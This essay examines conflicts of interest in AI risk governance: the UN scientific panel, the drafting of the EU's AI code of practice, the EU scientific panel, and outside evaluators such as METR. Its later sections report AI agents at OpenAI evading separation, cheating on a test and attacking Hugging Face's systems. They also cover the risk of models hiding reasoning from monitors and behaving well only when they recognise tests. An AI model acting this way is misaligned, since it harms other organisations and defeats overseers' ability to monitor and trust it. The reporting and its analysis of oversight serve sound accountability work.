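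Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's report leaves out the people who design and train AI systems when it defines these systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Policies based on such a definition could make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Salvaggio attributes the wording to an apparent attempt at neutrality and traces similar changes through earlier definitions by other official bodies. The company employees therefore need not have suggested it, even though developers would benefit from weaker accountability. The panel also warns that AI capabilities are concentrated in a small number of firms, and someone promoting those firms' interests would be unlikely to add that warning.

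The critics also have ties, which they disclose. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received grants from Omidyar Network, as its editors note under the article by Tucker and colleagues. A similar paragraph of disclosures for each panel member would take up only a few pages in total.

### What has happened since July

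The panel does not appear to have replied to Tucker and colleagues or published any rules or declarations since their article. Its first thematic brief has made the need for a recusal rule more obvious, because it concerns an incident at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation there broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. According to the UN's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

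Three members of the panel work for companies with a direct interest in how people judge OpenAI. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and would lose money if the incident badly damaged the company. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees could have a reason to make the criticism harsher, but they would not want to encourage strict rules for every developer. The warning about training methods also applies to their own companies, which makes it unlikely that they shaped the brief simply to hurt a rival. The press release doesn't mention whether any of the three took part in the drafting or recused themselves.

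Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his newspaper's investigation. No UN document seems to confirm the acknowledgement, so it deserves some caution. The kind of financing also matters, because a donor who owns shares in Anthropic can profit from a favourable report, while one who gave money to OpenAI as a charity may have nothing to gain from it. A panel member with a grant from either donor is tied to the company only through that donor.

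In a statement supporting the brief, Guterres encouraged outside experts from "frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Before they do, the panel should decide whether to publish their comments. Its next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### Papers that company staff write with academics

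Company employees and academics also write papers on AI risk together, outside any official body. They choose their own co-authors, so they don't claim to represent science in general. Readers may treat a paper as representative anyway if its authors are famous enough.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, along with academics from the United States, China and elsewhere. The document sorts AI safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

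People with opposed interests can agree on a research agenda fairly easily, because saying that a question deserves study doesn't commit anyone to an answer. A developer's employee can support research on how to shut down a misbehaving agent without admitting that the company's present method is inadequate. Company influence is more likely to affect which questions the agenda includes. For example, developers might prefer research on technical safeguards to research on whether they should release a model at all. The agenda could then favor developers even if every question on it were worth studying.

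The steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and its member companies fund it. A seat on a steering committee normally carries more influence than an invitation to a conference, because such committees help decide what the participants discuss. Unlike naming OpenAI, naming the Forum discloses the company tie only to readers who know what it is. Others could easily take it for a research institute.

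In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper with company leaders, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper was about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI. Outsiders badly need developers' help on this subject because much of the relevant work happens inside their companies. The companies also have a great deal to lose, since limits on automated research would affect their plans for future models.

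Pachocki's and Clark's employers are easy to identify, and employment is their most important tie to the companies. Readers can't learn from an employer's name how many shares an author owns, whether the company's lawyers read the draft, or which sentences the authors argued about. Clark very likely has a large financial stake in Anthropic because he co-founded it. Co-authors normally approve a paper's final text, so their names are better evidence of personal agreement than a seat on a panel of 40 whose members need not endorse every point. Co-authorship is weaker evidence of what each author would have written alone, since Pachocki might have accepted a stronger warning than he wanted, or Hinton a weaker one.

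Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped to organise the 2025 Singapore conference and co-wrote the September paper. The groups behind these projects do differ, and Bengio's views are not those of a company. But because the groups share a leading member, their similar conclusions count for less than the same conclusions from people who had never worked together. A minister who reads all four documents might think that four separate groups had confirmed the conclusions.

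### Warnings against an author's own interest

A warning about the dangers of AI can seem more credible from Pachocki or Clark than from a professor, because they know the technology from the inside and the warning could lead to rules that cost their employers money. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that were harmful to the speaker, assuming that people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

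The strength of this argument depends on how often the same people would issue the warning if the danger were not real. As an invented example, suppose company scientists would warn the public in 60 of every 100 cases where a danger was real, and in 10 of every 100 where it wasn't. A reader who started out thinking the danger was as likely as not should consider it about 86% likely after a warning, because the odds are now 60 to 10. Now suppose warnings also bring the company some hidden benefit, so its scientists would issue them in 40 of every 100 cases where there was no danger. The odds fall to 60 to 40, and the reader should be only 60% confident.

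Warnings can benefit a company in several ways. Salvaggio regards talk of existential risk as free publicity for the industry, because the idea that AI might overpower humanity makes its products seem impressive. Expensive safety rules may also hurt a small competitor more than a large developer that already employs hundreds of safety researchers. An industry-wide slowdown could help whichever company was ahead. Attention to future catastrophes can also distract from lawsuits over present harms. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN report covers these harms in much less depth than frontier AI, although they link its priorities to the research interests of prominent panel members, not to the companies.

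The publicity theory explains some warnings better than others. A general statement that AI could become uncontrollable does a developer little harm and may flatter its engineers, but an admission that its own agents broke into another company's systems is embarrassing, could lead to legal claims and gives customers a reason to leave. Such a specific admission deserves more trust than a general warning from the same person. So does a proposal that would bind the author's own employer first, especially if it includes a date or a measurable limit.

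Former employees have less to protect. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the people who build AI think it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Neither company was still paying him, so it is harder to explain his warning as advertising. But a warning that involves personal sacrifice shows at most that the person giving it is sincere. Anthropic attracted many people who already feared advanced AI, and a person can give up a good job over a fear that turns out to be wrong.

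Reassuring statements by company employees call for the opposite adjustment. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, a reporter at an event in New York on 21 September asked about warnings such as Coxon's. Barral replied that scientists should invest in understanding what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Google DeepMind, where she works, would very likely agree. But the panel's co-chairs, neither of whom works for an AI company, said similar things at the same event. Maria Ressa, a journalist, criticised the habit of treating AI as either the end of the world or nothing to worry about, and Bengio called for a "global rational discussion" instead of shouting. Their agreement makes it less likely that Barral's job explains her answer.

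The panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI appears in a report whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Because of the disclaimer, the warning can't be taken as an admission by the industry, though anyone campaigning for regulation could present it as one. Barral, Nickel and Tadesse may each believe the warning, or may have accepted it as the view of the other members, and the panel has published nothing that shows which.

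## The European Union: a code drafted with developers and an independent panel

The European Union let AI developers help shape the detailed rules for their most capable models, but barred their employees from the scientific panel that advises on enforcing those rules. Both arrangements come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Developers had separate meetings with the experts who drafted the rules, and those experts relaxed at least one requirement in the way Google and Microsoft had asked, though the available evidence doesn't prove that they did so because of the companies' request. The panel is better protected from companies, but it depends heavily on the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints its members, judges their conflicts of interest and can close its warnings without acting on them.

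### Who wrote the code

The AI Act requires developers (called "providers" in the Act) to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the details, which the Act leaves open. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following the code, or they must show it in some other way.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, organised the drafting. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024) invited providers, other businesses, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics to take part. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance.

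Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code. The call reserved these posts for academics and other independent experts, and the AI Office chose among the volunteers based on their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. Yoshua Bengio led the group on risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of the Foundation Model Transparency Index was a vice-chair for transparency and copyright.

The chairs' task differed from that of scientists writing an expert assessment. The final code was supposed to reflect the participants' submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect convincingly. The chairs therefore had to consider what companies and all the other participants wanted, so the process was designed to give companies some influence. The fair questions are whether companies had more influence than other participants, and whether the others could see that influence.

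The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They had planned to finish by May, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules took effect.

The chairs needed approval for their work from the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that both confirmed the code was adequate.

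Developers also had leverage over the text because signing was voluntary. A chair who thought a measure was right still had to consider whether keeping it would lead an important developer to refuse to sign. The AI Office planned a closing meeting at which providers could say whether they expected to use the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign the second draft without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon eventually signed, and Meta refused.

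### Separate meetings for developers

The main criticism of the process comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. The report draws on leaked lobbying papers and on interviews, several of them anonymous, and argues that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" over everyone else.

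The providers' most important advantage was a series of workshops at which only they could talk to the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a first draft, and the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows a fourth round in late March 2025. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

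About 350 other organisations had to rely on the general meetings and written comments. They submitted questions before each meeting through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials at the workshop told them that only minor changes were still possible.

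*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. This is hard to accept, because the Commission's own timeline includes workshops that other participants could not attend. The Commission's better argument is that the extra access was justified. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the code is mainly addressed to providers and that the AI Act gives them a role in drafting it. The Act allows the AI Office to invite all providers, and allows civil society and others to support the process. Companies also know best whether a proposed test can be carried out.

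Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Developers were outnumbered, since about 400 organisations took part and only around 30 received invitations to the provider workshops. But participants in a small workshop can argue a point at length with the chairs, while a campaigner in a crowded online meeting may not get to ask a question.

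Sharing minutes might have made the arrangement acceptable. The AI Office had promised to keep the workshops transparent, for example by giving minutes to all participants, and the Commission said again in December that it would share them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. If so, a copyright group or a disability charity could not have answered the arguments companies made to the chairs, because it would not have known what they were. The Commission and the AI Office did not respond to the two groups behind the report before it was published.

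Complaints about access continued until shortly before the code was published. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The chairs had not published a draft since March, so outsiders could not see how the text was changing.

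### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover.

Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French businesses adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, during the drafting. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for access to task forces and a say in its research priorities.

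According to insiders quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, the consultants managed contacts with participants, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. They did not write the code, and most of their work was administrative, but summarising comments can affect the result. The chairs had hundreds of submissions to deal with and could have missed an awkward objection if a summary left it out. The campaigners found no example of this.

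The two groups base their case on the Commission's tender, which barred conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". In June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, arguing that the Commission should have rejected the consultants. They told Table.Media that the Commission had still not responded to them by then (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision.

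In a similar case in November 2020, the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). The code consultants' conflict of interest looks less serious, because they mostly supported other people's drafting, whereas BlackRock was writing a study on a market in which it invested.

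Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has co-written a study of conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that the consultants' ties did not automatically amount to a conflict. He said that hiring them was not illegal but could be politically problematic, and he wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. The other two did not respond.

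### How discrimination became an optional risk

The treatment of discrimination is the clearest test of whether companies changed the code. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the list, so companies would have to assess and mitigate it. It also created a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued that discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

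Corporate Europe Observatory saw the two companies' lobbying papers, found that they made this request in identical words, and concluded that the companies had coordinated. The companies may instead have copied the text from a trade association, but competitors would still have been making the same demand. But the papers went to EU member states, and the campaigners do not show that the chairs read them.

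The chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A simple program that screens job applications can also discriminate illegally, so a lawyer could argue that discrimination is not specific to advanced AI. The Act also has separate rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit.

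Others read the law differently. The definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the AI Office's 2024 call had paraphrased it so that such harm was sufficient on its own. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that providers must assess all systemic risks, even when other companies also have a legal duty to deal with them. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quoted a complaint from members of the European Parliament to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

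Politics may also have mattered. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a month before the third draft, the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised at the summit that the code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. So even if the chairs were responding to the Commission's new priorities, company pressure may have helped to set those priorities.

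Companies did not get everything they asked for. For instance, they resisted outside evaluation of their models, but the final code requires it in many cases. Under the code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

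The record therefore shows that companies pressed for this change and got it, but it doesn't show that their pressure caused it. The pressure probably helped, since they asked for exactly this change between the two drafts. But the legal argument was reasonable enough that the chairs could have accepted it on its merits. Providers held workshops with the chairs in the week of 20 January 2025, between the second and third drafts. Minutes of those workshops might show whether the companies raised discrimination and how the chairs replied.

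### The scientific panel's rules on ties

The AI Act is much stricter about the scientists who advise on its enforcement. *Article 68* requires a scientific panel whose members are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. "AI systems" covers far more than frontier models, so members must be independent of ordinary software firms that sell an AI product as well as of OpenAI. This rule would probably have kept all six company employees off the UN's panel.

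Two further documents explain what independence means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) excludes a provider's employees and anyone with a contract with a provider "which could affect their independence". The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits that qualification and appears to forbid every contract with a provider. Taken literally, this would disqualify a professor who pays for ChatGPT, so the regulation's version makes more sense. It also gives the Commission more discretion, because someone has to decide which contracts could affect independence.

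The call includes a declaration form that covers the ties for which there is no automatic ban.

| Tie | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Current job with an AI provider | Barred |
| Current contract with an AI provider | Barred, under the regulation only if it could affect independence |
| Job, consultancy or advisory post in the field within the past five years | Declared, then judged by the Commission |
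| Research support for the expert or the expert's institution within the past five years | Declared, then judged by the Commission |
| Shares worth more than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5% of its votes | Declared, then judged by the Commission |
| Smaller shareholding | No specific question, but the form asks about anything else that could undermine independence |
| Relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent | Declared, then judged by the Commission |

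Applicants also state on the form whether they have held a post in which they defended an opinion in the field. WHO may take this kind of interest into account too.

The five-year period is slightly longer than WHO's. But the European Medicines Agency is stricter about former employees and shareholders, because its restrictions on them are automatic. Under the AI panel's rules, someone could apply days after leaving a developer, while still holding a million euros' worth of its shares. The Commission would probably reject that person, but no rule requires it to.

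Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. They can refuse to appoint the expert or impose restrictions, such as barring them from attending certain meetings, drafting an opinion or voting. Members must report changes, including upcoming activities, so a member who accepts a job at a developer should report it before starting. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre share the panel's secretariat, which handles conflicts that come up later.

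The Commission publishes members' declarations for as long as they serve. It asks search engines not to list the declarations, which protects members' privacy, but a reader who searches for an expert's name may not find their declaration.

### The sixty members

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Most work at universities, and the rest at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*. The page links to the members' biographies and, unlike the UN panel's website, to their declarations of interests. The EU panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, as their chair.

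The panel includes people who used to work for developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton were at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls was at Google DeepMind. They can tell their colleagues how such companies make decisions. The declaration form covers any job at a developer within the past five years.

Some panel members come from organisations that test models in cooperation with developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has examined unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. The ban on contracts applies to "the expert", and it is unclear whether it also covers contracts between a developer and the expert's employer. However, the declaration form has applicants report monetary and non-monetary support for their research organisation, which could include early access to models.

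Four of the people who led the drafting of the code also sit on the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, who chaired the group on risk assessment. Their role in the drafting isn't a tie to a company, but they would be judging a text they helped write if the AI Office asked the panel whether the code's risk assessments work. The regulation lets the Commission consider conflicts of interest when it chooses members for a task, so the Commission could leave the four out of that one.

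### What the panel can do

The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without a request, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it.

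The AI Office then has two weeks to deal with the alert, starting when it considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or require the company to act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. If the AI Office decides to take no measures, it closes the alert. The regulation's list of documents that the secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but not alerts, so the public might never learn that 31 experts had raised one.

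The panel can also ask for information that a company has not published. This gives it an advantage over the International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel, which depend on what developers choose to share. A third of the members must authorise the request, and the AI Office decides whether it is necessary and proportionate. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission demands the information from the company.

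Only the members assigned to the task, normally a lead author and two contributors, may see what the company hands over, so the other members have to rely on the assigned members' account of it. The request must come from a lead author appointed for that task. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may have no such lead author, and would then have to work from public sources. They would also work unpaid, since the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

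On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and about models that improve themselves. The Commission's page reports no alerts so far.

### Inviting developers or keeping them out

As with medicines, the EU could lose little by excluding companies from the panel, because the Commission can order them to supply information. The code's drafters had less leverage. They needed to know what companies could realistically do, and a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have achieved very little. Excluding the companies from the drafting would not have removed the pressure to satisfy them, since they could still have refused to sign.

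Exclusion protects the panel's advice, but companies can still lobby the officials who receive it. A developer that wanted to stop an investigation would do better to persuade the Commission than the panel's 60 scientists, who cannot open investigations. The Commission decides whether to act on an alert and has promised to apply the AI Act in an innovation-friendly way. Publishing every alert, with trade secrets removed, would make it harder for the Commission to ignore one quietly.

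Developers can still give evidence at the panel's hearings, and the Commission has set up a separate Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and academics. The secretariat must publish the participants and conclusions of each hearing. The AI Office could have applied the same rule to the 2024 provider workshops without excluding any company.

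## Outside evaluators who work with a developer's access

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They can see more of the developer's internal evidence than scientific panels usually do, but only on terms the developer accepts. Unlike the European Commission, they cannot order a company to supply information. The developer can refuse a request or stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

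The non-profit METR has described the terms of its work with developers in unusual detail. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of the company's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In August 2026 METR and the non-profit Redwood Research reported on a serious incident at OpenAI.

### What the two sides agree

The developer and the evaluator must first agree on which questions the evaluator will examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. An evaluator who starts from the company's claims may miss a danger that the company left out.

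Outside evaluators can get a few weeks with an unreleased model, or broader access that includes training records, internal documents and conversations with staff. In return, they agree to confidentiality. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The company therefore reads the draft and asks for removals. Companies have a fair reason to protect trade secrets, but the same facts can be essential for judging a risk. For example, competitors want to know how a developer trained a model, and so does anyone trying to understand why it misbehaved.

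Confidentiality can protect the evaluator's work too. OpenAI had seen most of the FrontierMath problems before its model's score on them was publicized. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test questions.

An evaluator's independence also depends on the terms of payment and publication. A fee gives the evaluator a reason to please the client, and a right to publish means little if the company can remove the main finding. Some evaluators rely on the developer to report their results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

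METR has gradually obtained better terms. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. The participating companies had no right to approve the published text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. METR says the pilot was not designed to hold the companies robustly to account.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

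In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in harmful ways, such as corrupting safety research or inserting hidden flaws in code. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and called the report practice for obligations the company might take on later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day, agreed with the overall conclusion.

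Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of danger. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about an early version of Opus 4. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that no training had secretly reduced the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

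Anthropic revised parts of its report because of a follow-up question from METR. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works less well if training has taught the model to leave out suspicious reasoning. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider with only the public version of the report could not have caught this.

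METR had to trust other answers that it could not directly verify, such as Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training from one model to the next. It also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the official answers. By the time of publication it had done one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

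Anthropic removed details from the public version about how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and what research it had under way. It marked each removal and asked METR to comment publicly on the removals, which METR judged justified. The only removed facts METR considered material to its own assessment were how much more training Opus 4 had received than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

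A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. The two sides informally understood that the review was only to prevent leaks. Anthropic made no changes, and METR reports that the process did not affect its conclusions or tone. But if Anthropic had objected to a conclusion, METR would have had only that informal understanding to rely on.

METR classed each of its objections to Anthropic's reasoning as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would probably overturn the main conclusion. The published review has nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones. In its main objection, METR argued that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out the possibility that Opus 4 pursues bad aims without ever writing them down, and behaves well in safety tests because it recognises them.

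The review makes 12 objections, down from 23 in an earlier draft (17 minor and six significant). According to METR, Anthropic dealt with many of the problems by improving its report, and some of the 12 are new. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but also with METR having yielded to Anthropic in private. Readers cannot compare the two versions because the review does not reproduce the earlier draft.

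METR was more open about a later review of another Anthropic risk report. In May 2026 it published both the original and the updated version of the review, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research and development. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before, so in this case an unfavourable finding did not stop the developer from working with the evaluator again.

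The 2025 review contains no statement about payment or other ties. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work, but it should have mentioned one connection. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky was then the foundation's co-chief executive. He is now at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the report that METR reviewed, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Three-year-old grants to METR's former parent are unlikely to have softened the review, but a declaration form like WHO's, which covers the previous four years, would have given METR an obvious place to mention the connection.

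### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They worked together to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

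OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was largely yes. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it takes some attention away from OpenAI's safeguards, whose effectiveness the agreement put out of scope.

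The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the extent of the security breach, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used similar unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a thorough investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. The investigators could not do this in their six days at OpenAI, and did not claim to have done so.

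OpenAI's first selection of evidence was too narrow. The original plan was for two days on site, and for the first two visits the team worked with about 285 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Authors who receive selected evidence seldom get to check the selection, but this team could. It traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

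The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published version, which paraphrases some of the others.

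OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the removal. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour would want to know.

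The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after other comments from OpenAI. In METR's 2025 review, by contrast, Anthropic's check of the text led to no change in tone. Emphasis and tone affect how serious an incident seems to readers who don't study the evidence. The investigators' report does not show the earlier wording or list the suggestions they rejected.

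METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it disclosed that it had used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. More importantly, the investigators disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiation of removals, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. Such frank accounts of pressure on authors are rare, but this one would have been even more useful if it had identified the passages affected.

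### Credits, donors and former colleagues

The free model access did not make METR financially dependent on OpenAI. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and a $400,000 bill would have been less than 1% of that. OpenAI's other help was harder to replace. The company let the team run the model ten times as fast on the last visit as on the first, and supplied a version without the usual restrictions on hacking topics, which METR describes as crucial to the work.

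The arrangement also made the investigators rely on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the text, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators warn that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents they described, and say they could not rule out deliberate deception. Using a competitor's model for part of the analysis would have provided a check, if OpenAI had let that model read its confidential records.

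Most non-profit evaluators rely on donations instead of fees, but a donor can have a stake in a developer. Redwood Research received much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. A donor with shares in Anthropic might in theory welcome a harsh report on OpenAI or a gentle one on Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected the August report. If anything, its authors softened the text in response to OpenAI's comments. Still, a list of large donors and their holdings in developers would let readers consider such ties for each report.

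People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. According to MINT Research, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research. AVERI works on methods for auditing developers. Former employees know which official answers to doubt, but they may also have friends at the company or own shares in it. Wijk also sits on the EU's scientific panel. If the panel has to advise on OpenAI's models, he will be judging a company that gives METR access.

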